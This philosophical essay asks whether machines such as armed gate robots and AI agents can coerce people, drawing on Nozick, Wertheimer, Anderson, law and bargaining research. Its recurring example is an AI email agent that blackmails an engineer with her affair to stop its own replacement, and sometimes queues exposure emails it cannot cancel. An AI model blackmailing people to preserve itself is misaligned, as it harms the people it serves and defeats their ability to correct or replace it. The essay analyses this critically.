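An obvious test for the email agent is to tell it that the engineer has called off the replacement. If it then stops the blackmail, that is some evidence that it was using the blackmail to prevent the replacement. Ward and colleagues tried a few experiments of this kind on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

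Another of these single-conversation demonstrations gave an awkward result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues see two explanations. The model may not have recognised the recipe until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach him. Or it may have recognised the recipe all along, and the mention of C-4 led it to put more weight on avoiding harm, relative to being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to teach him.

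The email experiment could go wrong in the same way. News that the replacement has been cancelled also ends the crisis, and an agent might behave differently without a crisis for many reasons. A better test would cancel the replacement in several different ways and compare the results with a version in which the engineer cancels something irrelevant, such as a dental appointment.

Some philosophers would object to attributing intentions to an AI system even after a clear result on the behavioural test. Murray Shanahan warned in 2022 against using words like "believes", "knows" and "intends" in ways that anthropomorphise language models. Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog*, by contrast, that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) offers a way to postpone the dispute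 by using "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" for states that one can attribute to a system based on its behaviour, whether or not it has a mind. The behavioural test looks for similar states.

Coercion may require no more than an intention in the functional sense. Requiring an aim was meant to exclude misheard highwaymen, friendly warnings and bad weather, and a functional intention is enough to do that. It also explains why the engineer received this particular message and what would make the messages stop. The sceptic can answer that the man with the knife at least wants the nurse's keys in the way that people want things, and that coercion is bad because the victim has to serve a will like their own. That may be right about the part of the harm that Garnett describes, but it is a less persuasive reason to deny that the email agent used the coercer's technique.

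### Companies, states and baboons

People already speak of coercion by companies and other things that are not individual human beings. List and Pettit (2011), in *Group Agency*, explain how a group can be an agent. On their account, an agent must represent how things are, have motivations about how they should be, and be able to act on both. One of their examples of a simple agent is a small robot that moves around a table setting fallen cylinders upright.

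A group's attitudes can also differ from those of its members. Suppose the three directors of a water company have agreed to threaten a customer with disconnection only if she owes the money and the law allows it. Anna believes both. Ben thinks she owes the money but the law forbids disconnection. Carla thinks the law allows it but the customer owes nothing. If the board votes on each question separately, the answer to each is yes by two votes to one. The company therefore sends the threat, although two of its directors think it shouldn't.

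The example supports the case that machines can coerce, because it shows that a coercer's aim need not match what most of the people involved want. But it does not show that an aim can exist with no people behind it. Anna, Ben and Carla understand what a threat is, and a court could ask each of them to explain their vote, whereas nobody voted for the email agent's threat. One might say that the company and its software together form one large agent, but the company could reply that its decision-making procedures never produced the decision to threaten.

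Miotto argues in *Don't Feel Threatened by Law* that legal systems rarely make conditional threats to citizens, although political philosophers often assume that the law threatens citizens with penalties. If he is right, the state is a poor model for a machine that coerces by making threats, though it would still be an example of coercion by force.

Biologists define coercion in animals without referring to the coercer's intentions. *Punishment in Animal Societies* (Clutton-Brock and Parker, 1995) describes punishment as a response to harmful behaviour, one that lowers the offender's fitness (roughly, its reproductive success) and discourages it from repeating the offence. *Male Aggression and Sexual Coercion of Females in Nonhuman Primates and Other Mammals* (Smuts and Smuts, 1993) defines sexual coercion as a male's use or threat of force that functions to make a female more likely to mate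 with him, and less likely to mate with others, at some cost to her. For example, a male hamadryas baboon bites the neck of a female who strays, and she learns to stay close to him. A biologist can classify this as coercion without knowing whether he planned it.

Training resembles natural selection closely enough to make the comparison tempting. If an agent made threats during training and these raised its score, the training would have preserved the threats because of their effects. But a definition based on function is looser than Ward and colleagues' test. Tripwire guns also exist because they keep people away, so function alone would make the gun a coercer. (A biologist could reply that the baboon gains from the female's obedience and the gun gains nothing. The same may be true of the email agent.)

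Biologists also use the term "sexual coercion" for insects, which nobody blames. The word therefore has a descriptive sense that can be applied to machines. A researcher could use this sense to count how often AI agents threaten each other, but it doesn't settle whether anybody has wronged the engineer.

### Dropping intention altogether

One could instead hold that a coercer needs no intentions. The walker would have had the same reasons for going home whether a man, a learning system or a tape recorder had been at the gate, and on this view any of them would have coerced her.

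Garnett describes a human case that seems to support this. A violent husband lashes out whenever he does not get his way, and his wife has no real choice but to cater to his wishes. He is too self-absorbed to notice that his violence has this effect. According to Garnett, she is subject to his will although he does not *subject* her to it. Garnett considers this a significant form of unfreedom, but he reserves the word "coercion" for the active kind. Even in the husband's case, he requires some explanatory connection between what the husband wants and what the wife does, and a tape recorder cannot meet that requirement because it has no wants.

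Without a requirement that coercers have intentions, or something like it, the weather could coerce people. Aristotle discussed people who throw cargo overboard in a storm to save the ship. A captain who does this has no acceptable alternative, but the storm does not coerce him the way pirates might. The fact that the robot shoots only if the walker passes doesn't distinguish it from the storm, because the ship will sink only if the captain keeps his cargo.

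Defining coercion by the options the target loses does not help either. Garnett imagines a highwayman who, unknown to anyone, would have collapsed from a heart attack if his victim had defied him. The victim could have kept his money and come to no harm, yet the highwayman coerced him.

The robot differs from the storm because the danger at the gate exists, and the walker hears about it, because this will keep her out. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Feinberg stipulates that the coercer has actively intervened in the target's options to control what happens if she refuses. But explaining a danger by its intended effect on the walker brings back an aim, whether it is the owner's or, in the functional sense, the robot's.

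Suppose a film crew left a broken prop at the gate, and it keeps playing the line "Turn back or I'll shoot." The walker would be just as frightened, but nobody would be trying to make her leave. This seems to be a misunderstanding, not coercion, which suggests that the target's situation alone is not enough for coercion. An intention in the functional sense is enough to distinguish the robot from the prop.

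### Duress, necessity and responsibility

In law, it can matter in practice whether pressure comes from a person. *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law* (2022) covers eight areas of American law that use the idea of coercion, including police searches, confessions and criminal defences. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), the US Supreme Court explained that the defence of *duress* traditionally covered pressure from other people's actions, while *necessity* covered physical forces that made breaking the law the lesser evil.

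Suppose the gate robot orders the walker to burn down a neighbour's empty barn, and she does so to avoid being shot. If the law treats the robot like a human coercer, she can plead duress. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, that defence depends on whether a person of reasonable firmness could have resisted the threat. If the law treats the robot as a physical force, she has to plead necessity and show that the fire was a lesser evil than her death. She would probably succeed either way. But if the robot threatens to break her arm unless she breaks the arms of two strangers, and she complies, a plea of duress might succeed, while necessity would fail because she did more harm than she avoided.

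The Code requires a threat of "unlawful force", and elsewhere defines that term to include force by an attacker who would have a defence such as lack of intent or mental capacity. If that definition applies here, the nurse has an excuse even though the man with the knife is not guilty of anything. A court could reason similarly about a robot, but it would still have to decide whether the force must come from a person. The classification matters less in England, where courts have recognised "duress of circumstances" since the 1980s. This defence can excuse people who act to escape serious danger even if nobody made a demand.

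According to Garnett, people usually conclude from a claim of coercion that the coercer acted wrongly, that the target is not fully responsible for what she did, and that nobody may hold her to what she agreed to. When the coercer is a machine, the first conclusion may be false even though the other two are true. If the robot has no duties, it cannot act wrongly, but the walker's fear is as good a reason to excuse her as it would be if a man had held the gun. Defenders of moralised definitions will find this harder to accept. Kiener reports that many of them hold that pressure reduces blame or invalidates consent only if it is wrongful. To excuse the walker, they would need to find a human wrongdoer or accept that something can threaten a person's rights without being capable of wronging her.

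Contracts made under threat raise a further difficulty. Suppose the email agent threatens the engineer into signing a support contract with the agent's supplier. American contract law generally lets people escape a contract that the other party obtained by threats. But if a third party made the threats, the law generally protects a firm that gave something of value in good faith and had no reason to know about them. The engineer would therefore want to show that the agent was acting for the supplier, roughly as a stockbroker acts for a client. A supplier that neither wanted the threat nor knew of it would deny this.

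Who is responsible for a machine's demand depends on what people wanted and what they knew. An owner who uses the gate robot to keep everyone out is a coercer, and the robot is the means of coercion. The company with the email agent had no such aim. At most, it was guilty of carelessness rather than blackmail, because it gave the agent access to private messages without supervision.

Whether the developer has the relevant intent depends partly on how one treats side effects. Ward and colleagues summarise the legal scholar Hal Ashton's requirements for a definition of algorithmic intent, which allow for *indirect* intent. On this view, a person who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the passengers' deaths, even though he doesn't want them to die. Similarly, a developer that released an agent knowing that it would almost certainly blackmail its users could indirectly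 intend the blackmail. Ward and colleagues' own definition covers only direct intent.

If an agent blackmails one user in a million and has fifty million users, its developer can be almost certain that it will blackmail somebody. But this knowledge may not amount to an intention to blackmail, since car makers also know that some of their cars will kill people, and people don't generally consider them murderers.

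There may also be nobody who deserves punishment. Philosophers call such cases *responsibility gaps*, and Tollon mentions a related *retribution gap*, where people feel a strong urge to punish somebody for harm that a machine caused but can find no appropriate person to punish. Victims can still be compensated when nobody is to blame. For example, the keeper of a tiger usually has to pay for the injuries it causes, whatever the tiger intended and however careful the keeper was. Legislators could impose the same rule on companies that use AI agents.

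The engineer still could not demand of the agent everything she could demand of a human blackmailer. Stephen White argues that a person who makes a conditional threat is unfairly making the target responsible for preventing what he threatens to do. If a man had written the emails, she could reply that he would be responsible for any exposure. The agent may have no responsibility for what it does, so she would have to direct that reply to the company that gave it access to her messages.

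## When a machine's conditional statement is a threat

A robber and a drug company with an expensive cure could both say "Your money or your life," and both would be telling the listener what will happen if she pays and if she doesn't. The payoffs don't distinguish a threat from an offer either. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as ordinary trade, because both parties are better off if the victim pays than if the extortionist carries out the threat. Distinguishing the robber from the drug company requires comparing what each proposes with a baseline.

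### Robbers, salesmen and slave owners

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to tell threats from offers, which starts by splitting the proposal into two conditional statements, one for each thing the target might do. If the outcome the target likes less would leave her worse off than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. Otherwise, it is an offer.

A robber's proposal consists of these two statements:

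- If she keeps her valuables, he will hurt her.
- If she hands them over, he won't.

She would rather not be hurt, so the first statement is the one to check. People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so the robber is making a threat. A travel salesman's proposal looks similar:

- If the customer pays, he gets a holiday.
- If he doesn't pay, he gets no holiday.

Here the customer likes the second outcome less. But going without a free holiday is normal, so the salesman is making an offer. Some proposals combine a threat with an offer, and philosophers call them "throffers". A landlord makes one if he offers his tenant two thousand pounds to leave and says he will smash up her car if she stays. This method classes throffers as threats, because the outcome the tenant likes less is worse than the normal one.

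The method runs into trouble when what normally happens is itself wrong. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer on a predictive baseline, since the owner would otherwise have beaten him, but a threat on a moralised baseline, since nobody ought to beat him at all. Most people would say the slave acts under a threat. When the two baselines disagree, Nozick uses the one the target prefers, and the slave would prefer the one without beatings.

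Michael Gorr asked why the target's preferences should matter only when the baselines give different results, and proposed using those preferences to decide every case. But people would prefer free electricity, so by Gorr's test, a power company that cuts off customers who don't pay their bills would be coercing them.

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion*, the best-known defence of a moralised account, uses a two-part test. First, the proposer must indicate that if the target refuses, he will make her worse off than she *ought* to be, which usually means violating her rights. Second, she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. The second part excludes trivial threats, and whether it is met depends on what the proposer demands. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but it might not excuse a murder.

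### A machine that has always cut people off

The choice of baseline matters more for machines because they can be more consistent than slave owners. Suppose a computer controls the heating in a block of flats. Every autumn it sends the tenants new terms to accept, and it has always cut off the heating of anyone who refused. This year the terms allow the landlord to record when tenants are at home and sell the records. The computer sends each tenant a message: "Accept the new terms by Sunday, or your heating will stop."

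On a predictive baseline drawn from the controller's record, the message is an offer of heating in return for data. Tenants who refuse normally lose their heating, so a tenant who refuses this year is no worse off than normal. But by the same reasoning, the first tenant to get such a message received a threat, while later tenants received offers with identical wording. A coercer could then turn his threats into offers just by carrying them out every time. This seems a good reason not to rely on the record alone.

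The baseline could instead be a prediction of what would have happened if the controller had never asked. The tenant's heating would have stayed on, so the message is a threat. However, this baseline also classifies any demand for payment as a threat if the recipient has been getting the service free by mistake.

On a moralised baseline, the answer depends on her lease. If her rent includes heating, she is entitled to it whether or not she lets anyone record her movements, and the controller is threatening to take it away. If the lease leaves heating to a separate contract, and that contract has expired, the message may be an offer, though an unpleasant one. The controller's record makes no difference, except perhaps as evidence that earlier tenants knew what they were agreeing to.

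A threat of this kind might still not be coercive under the second part of Wertheimer's test. If the tenant can buy an electric heater for thirty pounds, she has a reasonable alternative.

Now suppose the controller detects electric heaters and switches off their sockets. It is then like Zimmerman's employer, who offers a badly paid job while keeping the worker from finding a better one. Zimmerman would compare the offer with the situation the worker would be in without that interference, and by that standard the offer is coercive. Similarly, the tenant's baseline would be a flat with a working electric heater, whatever the lease says about heating.

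If the employer did nothing to trap the worker, Zimmerman would call the low wage exploitation rather than coercion. Joan McGregor disagrees that what matters is how the worker came to be weak. She thinks it can be enough that the weaker party has nowhere else to turn, and that the stronger party has influence over whether she suffers serious harm and takes advantage of this. On her view, a controller in a remote village could coerce tenants without interfering with their sockets if nobody there sells heaters and the winter is dangerous. This plausibly describes the controller's power, but McGregor's view would also imply that the village's only doctor coerces his patients if he charges a high fee, and many people would prefer to call him greedy.

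### Threat or warning

When a robot guarding a gate says "If you pass this gate, I will shoot," it sounds like a threat, but it might be a warning. Someone giving a warning reports that an act will have a bad result, and doesn't propose to cause that result in order to pressure the listener. A man with violent nightmares might tell a guest, "If you wake me suddenly, I will hit you." He would be the one hitting, but he couldn't control it, and he is trying to protect the guest. If a fixed rule makes the robot's gun fire at anyone who passes, and nothing else in its software can override that rule, the robot's statement looks rather like the man's.

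One difference is that somebody installed the gun to keep people out, while nobody gave the man his nightmares to keep guests quiet. If an army mines a road to close it and puts up a sign reading "Mines. Keep out," the sign is part of a threat. An identical sign that a charity later puts up at the other end of the road is a warning, because the charity had no part in laying the mines. So when a machine only plays a recording and follows a fixed rule, its sentence is the threat of whoever set up the danger to keep people away.

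That person need not be the programmer, who may have written a general rule for a security product without ever hearing of this estate. In that case, she has about as much to do with the threat as the printer who made the army's sign. The owner who switched the robot on at this gate is a better candidate, provided he knew what it would do.

The robot itself is a better candidate for the source of the threat if its software selects the penalty as well as the words. Gideon Yaffe observes that coercers generally "track" their victims' compliance. A robber doesn't usually care which harm he threatens, and if his victim isn't afraid of it, he will look for one that works. One could test the robot for this by sending a walker towards it in body armour. If it only repeats its sentence, it is behaving like a sign, but if it threatens to shoot her dog instead, it is adjusting the threat to what she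 cares about. The case for calling the threat the robot's own is then much stronger, at least if a functional aim is enough for coercion.

A machine could also create the danger and then give up control of it. Suppose that the email agent schedules its messages to the engineer's husband for Friday and gives up its permission to cancel them, so that they will be stopped only if the replacement order is withdrawn. If it tells her this, it is making a threat, even though it is accurately describing a process it can no longer change, because it set up that process to put pressure on her. Otherwise a blackmailer could turn a threat into a warning by posting the letter to a solicitor with instructions to release it unless the victim complied.

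### Whether a machine can threaten anyone in words

Some philosophers would object that a machine can neither threaten nor warn, because it doesn't perform speech acts. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three things a speaker does, and *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies his distinction to a chatbot that tells a user "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. Producing the sentence is a *locutionary* act. Asserting something, and so claiming to know it, is an *illocutionary* act. Getting the user to rely on it is a *perlocutionary* act. The loudspeaker at the gate produced a sentence, and the sentence sent the walker home. The dispute is about whether the loudspeaker also performed the illocutionary act of threatening her.

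In John Searle's classification, threats are *commissives*, which commit the speaker to a future action, as promises do. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider commissives inappropriate for language systems, which have no bodies or psychology. That may be a good reason to design systems that don't produce commissives, but a system that does produce them could still be threatening someone.

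Most of the debate concerns assertion, and opinions differ widely. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) lists Gubelmann, and Rosen and Dale, among those who deny that language models perform speech acts. In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Williams and Bayne take seriously both the idea that chatbots assert things and the objections to it. Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* that anything capable of assertion must produce outputs whose function is to describe and, because assertion is a social practice with norms, that the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it.

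Threats probably don't require a speaker whom others can sanction, since a robber whom nobody will ever catch can still threaten people. Threats also commit the speaker to less than promises do. Someone who breaks a promise lets the other person down, but a robber who doesn't carry out a threat to shoot does not let his victim down.

However, the robber also says that he won't shoot if the victim pays. This does resemble a promise, and without it she would have no reason to pay. But she only needs to be able to predict that he will leave her alone if she pays, and his word is presumably not worth much anyway. People can often predict that of a machine, even if machines perhaps can't make promises.

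*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses a similar point about assertion. A computer's airport announcement may be as informative as the same announcement made by an employee, so why should only the employee's count as an assertion? If assertion requires beliefs and intentions, one could call the computer's version a "quasi-assertion". Likewise, even if the walker at the gate faced only a quasi-threat, it was still sensible for her to go home.

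Another approach is to attribute a chatbot's speech acts to its owners, as most researchers on the subject do, according to Löhr (2025) in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. This fits the ransomware but not the email agent, whose threat nobody at the company wanted.

Löhr rejects the approach for a different reason. When people speak, they take on commitments to each other, and he thinks an owner who wasn't part of the conversation can't take the speaker's place. He sees a dilemma: either chatbots don't really speak, or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility to include them. For threats, accepting that chatbots don't really speak matters less than it seems to. The engineer's problem is that the agent will send the messages unless she gives in, and she could have that problem even if the agent had let her find this out without writing to her.

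### When a threat is worth giving in to

The engineer may have reason to doubt the agent, because language models often say they will do things that they have no means of doing. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Commitments* with 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." A chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it cannot send that reminder. Four fairly small open-weight models, given no tools and no information about when they would run, failed in 45.9% of their responses, either by promising an action they couldn't perform or by claiming to have performed it already. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, though it also judged the responses.

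These were helpful promises, but a threat to send emails on Friday can be empty for the same reason, because an agent that won't be running on Friday can't send them. Tang and colleagues call a promise "anchored" when the model uses a suitable tool in the same turn, for example by scheduling the reminder. By analogy, the email agent's threat is anchored once the emails are queued. An engineer who can see the queue has a much better reason to believe the threat.

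A simple formula shows how belief affects compliance. Let *d* be the cost of complying, *h* the loss if the threat is carried out, and *p* the probability, in the target's view, that this will happen if she refuses. If she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average loss, she complies when

*p* × *h* > *d*.

If she would lose 100 by complying and the threatened loss is 400, the threshold is *p* = 100/400 = 0.25. She refuses at *p* = 0.2, where her average loss from refusing is 80, and gives in at *p* = 0.3, where it is 120.

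The Daily Beast's *The GOP Masters of the Credible Threat* recounts an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who studied blackmail. A robber threatens to blow up himself and a bank teller. She hands over some money. He notices that there is more and demands the rest, but she refuses. If she put *p* at 0.3 and *h* at 400, she would give up 100 but not a further 150. To get the rest, the robber has to make her more certain that he will carry out the threat.

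A threat is hard to make credible when carrying it out would also kill the threatener. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) describes the general problem, which is that threats are usually costly or irrational to carry out, and lists four remedies. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up something that he will forfeit if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational himself.

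The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that threats are generally useful only if the coercer can carry them out without suffering harm comparable to the target's. In his *National Security Strategy* lecture notes, Slantchev (2014) rejects a similar claim, that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the one who executes it. He says that one way to make a threat credible is to reduce one's own freedom of action, which helps explain why the claim fails. Once coercers can no longer back down, the harm they would suffer by carrying out the threat is no longer a reason to doubt that they will.

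### Handing the trigger to a machine

Thomas Schelling's example of such a commitment is a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the car has won, if the other driver can still steer. A coercer can do something similar by automating a threat. Suppose a ruler would carry out a disastrous threat only one time in ten, but a machine programmed to do it would carry it out nine times in ten. If *h* is 400, automating the threat raises the largest demand the target would meet from 40 to 360.

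Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea on nuclear threats in *Out of the Loop*. Political scientists have long doubted such threats because a leader who carried one out might destroy his own country. Pauly and McDermott stress that he would still have to consciously choose to use the weapons. A computer wouldn't hesitate unless somebody programmed it to. Even the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system still relied partly on a human decision. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

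In the first of three experiments, 800 British citizens read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 in which Russia gave NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat. About half were told that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision to launch. The others were told that an AI system would launch automatically and that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was switched on.

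Automation made the threat more believable. Participants put the chance of a nuclear attack over 12.3 percentage points higher when the launch was automatic. They were also more reluctant to defy Russia: 20% strongly opposed crossing its red line, compared with 10.9% when Putin would decide whether to launch. In the formula, a 12.3-point increase would raise *p* from 0.20 to about 0.32, enough to make someone with a threshold of 0.25 give in.

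This experiment made the contrast very clear by telling participants that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this phrase in a second experiment with about 1,060 members of the public and a third with 117 Members of Parliament. They describe the evidence from all three as somewhat inconsistent. The participants were also imagining a crisis, and they had no doubt that the system existed and was active. A real government would have to convince its enemies of this, and they might suspect that somebody had kept an override.

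Automation may also make accidents more likely. The public, though not the MPs, thought that an automated system was more likely to launch by mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this could make nuclear coercion more effective, because brinkmanship works by increasing the perceived risk. But it depends on whether giving in removes the risk. Let *q* be the probability that the target suffers the harm even if she complies. She then has reason to comply only when

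(*p* − *q*) × *h* > *d*.

If a faulty gate robot shoots 90% of walkers who pass and 70% of those who turn back, passing adds only 0.2 × 400 = 80 to a walker's expected loss from being shot. Turning back would mean a loss of 100, so she has no reason to do it, although she has good reason to be terrified. A coercer therefore needs a machine that reliably spares walkers who turn back and reliably shoots those who pass.

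Making a threat automatic also makes it harder to threaten without following through. People sometimes think it right to threaten something that it would be wrong to do, and nuclear deterrence may be an example. *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein, 2022) discusses police officers who threaten to shoot a fleeing suspect. Killing someone presumed innocent just to stop him running away would be excessive, yet the threat seems legitimate, and in some cases so does following through. An officer can decide whether to shoot after the suspect has ignored the threat, whereas the owner of an automatic gun has to decide before he knows who will be at the gate.

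### Paying to stop someone burning her own money

When the target of a threat is a machine, its designers can choose which outcomes it tries to avoid, and *surrogate goals* use this to make threats less harmful. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes business decisions for him. His rival Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob could prepare for this by making his agent as averse to Alice burning $100 of her own money as it is to the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead. The agent would be as likely to give in as before, but if it refused and she carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing.

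Suppose that leaving the market costs Bob 100 and the advertisements would cost him 400. His agent gives in to half of Alice's threats, and she carries out the threat whenever the agent refuses. Without the surrogate goal, Bob's average loss is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 400 = 250. If she threatens to burn money instead, his average loss is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Alice does equally well in both cases.

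Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a threat to burn money that would cost the threatener the same. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the other version, it threatens to burn its own money instead. They wanted a model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

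They compared four methods:

- *A simple prompt* explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning* trained the model further on examples of the desired responses.
- *A three-step procedure* asked the model whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model never knew in the last step that the original threat was harmless.
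- *The three-step procedure with extra training* also fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning matched the responses best. The three-step procedure was close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old by the time the paper appeared, and only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned. GPT-3.5 refused to do the rewriting so often that the three-step procedure produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

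A surrogate goal should change what an agent does only when someone makes a threat. For example, Bob wouldn't want his agent to campaign against artists who burn banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which nobody had made a threat but a model could prevent money from burning. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices least, by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the fine-tuned models. It also had little or no effect on tests of general ability, whereas the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus perform considerably worse, mostly because the model refused more questions.

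Suppose Bob's agent gives up the market to stop Alice from burning her money. It isn't obvious that anyone has coerced it. Alice has made a threat on a predictive baseline, since people don't normally burn $100 and the agent ranks that outcome below the normal one. But she has a right to burn her own money, so on a moralised baseline she hasn't made a threat. This is the reverse of the slave case, where there was a threat only on the moralised baseline.

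Nozick's conditions refer to what the target finds undesirable, so he could count the agent as coerced if a functional preference is enough. Smith and colleagues would probably agree, since their definition requires only a cost that the target is motivated to avoid. Joel Feinberg would probably agree too, because he measures coercion by the pressure a threat puts on the particular person who receives it. His account implies that a person with a dire fear of being patted on the back could be coerced by a threat to pat him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this result troubling. Giving an agent a surrogate goal means deliberately giving it a fear of this kind.

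Wertheimer's test gives the opposite answer, because Alice isn't threatening to violate anyone's rights. It also implies that ScamCo makes a threat when it talks about spreading rumours but not when it talks about burning money, even if the agent responds identically to both. Anderson's enforcement approach also excludes Alice's case, because she doesn't need power over others to burn her own money.

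The first answer describes Alice's behaviour better. She would have no interest in burning money if the agent didn't mind, and would go back to the advertisements if she learned it was only pretending to mind. Oesterheld and colleagues stress that surrogate goals work only if the threatener believes in them. Bob's protection therefore depends on Alice believing that a harmless fire will really pressure his agent.

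## Demands backed by a show of force

Suppose the robot at the gate never mentions shooting. When the walker comes up the track, the robot says only, "This track is private. Please go back." She keeps walking. The robot rolls into her path and points its gun at her chest, and she goes home by the road.

One can stretch Nozick's conditions to cover a robot that raises its gun at a walker. They require the coercer to communicate what will happen if the target refuses, and raising a gun arguably does that. But whether this is coercion then depends on what the movement meant, and it may have meant nothing, since the gun might follow whatever the camera detects. It may be better to begin with what the robot can do to the walker.

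### Coercion as enforcement

Anderson begins with the coercer's power. His enforcement approach answers four questions:

- *What does the coercer do?* He creates a difference in power between himself and the target, or draws on an existing one for which she is not at fault. He uses it to limit what she can do, either by disabling or restraining her directly or by threatening to.
- *What makes this possible?* He is willing and able to use powers against her that she can't or won't use against him.
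- *How does her situation change?* She loses some options at once, or she has to do what he demands because she has no other practical way to avoid or escape what he threatens.
- *What counts as an instance of coercion?* The coercer's own activity does. It may affect many of the target's actions, one of them, or none.

Nozick, by contrast, tied coercion to a particular act that the target gave up. Anderson considers this too narrow and gives the ban on opium as an example. Hardly anyone in the West weighs the penalties and decides not to smoke it, because the ban has largely removed the option from people's minds. The ban is still coercive, although nobody could list the decisions it changed.

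Anderson thinks coercion requires the power to stop a person from doing a wide range of things. Anyone who can kill her, lock her up or stun her has this power. He extends this to people who can deny her food, shelter or tools, and suggests that a few banks acting together might have it too. A teacher who takes marks off late homework doesn't have it, because the power to make someone slightly worse off is not enough.

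The size of a penalty matters less than the power to enforce it. A golf club might charge its members a larger fine than a city does for bad parking, but a member who no longer cares about golf can ignore the club. The city can keep raising the penalty until the driver can't ignore it. If both send fines automatically, only the city's software is part of a coercive system.

This approach suits machines better than Nozick's does. An engineer can inspect a robot's gun, speed and locks without knowing what went through the walker's mind. A patrol robot that circles a warehouse all night may address nobody in particular, and nobody can tell how many burglaries it prevents. Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* treats a sign reading "trespassers will be shot" as an implied threat aimed at everyone and probably at no one in particular. A robot that silently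 pins a burglar to the floor also coerces him, because this approach counts direct force as coercion.

Anderson's questions about power also draw attention to the walker's options for resisting, which a list of her beliefs would miss. He asks why the target of a threat doesn't disarm the coercer, retaliate or rely on the police. A walker with a heavy stick might make a human guard hesitate, but she can't deter a robot by threatening it back, because it doesn't fear injury or prison. She might still be able to disarm it by throwing her coat over its camera.

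The approach still needs somebody to intend the coercion. Anderson's remarks on officials suggest how to decide who that is. An official who keeps to her job does not coerce anyone herself, though the state may coerce people through her. She may coerce people herself if she uses her powers at her own discretion or for her own ends. A robot that applies its owner's rules resembles the obedient official. A robot that was supposed to deter poachers but starts driving off walkers is more like an official who exceeds her role, provided that a functional intention is enough for coercion.

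Blackmail fits Anderson's account less well. She gives less weight to blackmail that exploits the victim's own misconduct, because the victim put herself in the blackmailer's power. On this account, the email agent that threatens to expose the engineer's affair is at best a marginal case of coercion, though most people would think it a clear one.

### Having power and using it

Critics may object that this makes every powerful machine coercive. For example, a forklift could crush anyone in a warehouse, so the workers keep out of its way.

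Anderson replies that the coercer has to use the power. He argues that a large man and a small, unarmed woman can deal with each other as equals as long as the man gives her meaningful assurances that he isn't inclined to use his strength, but not once he shows that he is willing to use it. Likewise, the forklift's driver coerces nobody by moving pallets, but might coerce a worker by edging the forklift towards him while telling him to hurry up.

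The philosopher William Edmundson describes a harder case, in which a "98-pound weakling" builds up his muscles until the local bully leaves him alone. The weakling's strength has changed the bully's behaviour, but it would be odd to say that he coerced the bully. Anderson agrees, because he distinguishes strength that only blocks an attack from strength that is used, or threatened, to disable the attacker. A robot with thick armour that parks itself across a doorway is like the weakling, but a robot that would chase an intruder and stun him is not, even if its owner is fully entitled to use it.

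The reply is less convincing when someone has chosen where to put the machine. The weakling's muscles go wherever he does, but the owner put the armed robot at the gate so that people would see it. This resembles Anderson's central case, in which someone arms himself and then uses the weapons, or the threat of them, to constrain others. So the owner can be using power by putting the robot there, even before it does anything. The owner's purpose matters because a crane on a building site is much more powerful than the robot, but nobody put it there to keep walkers off a track.

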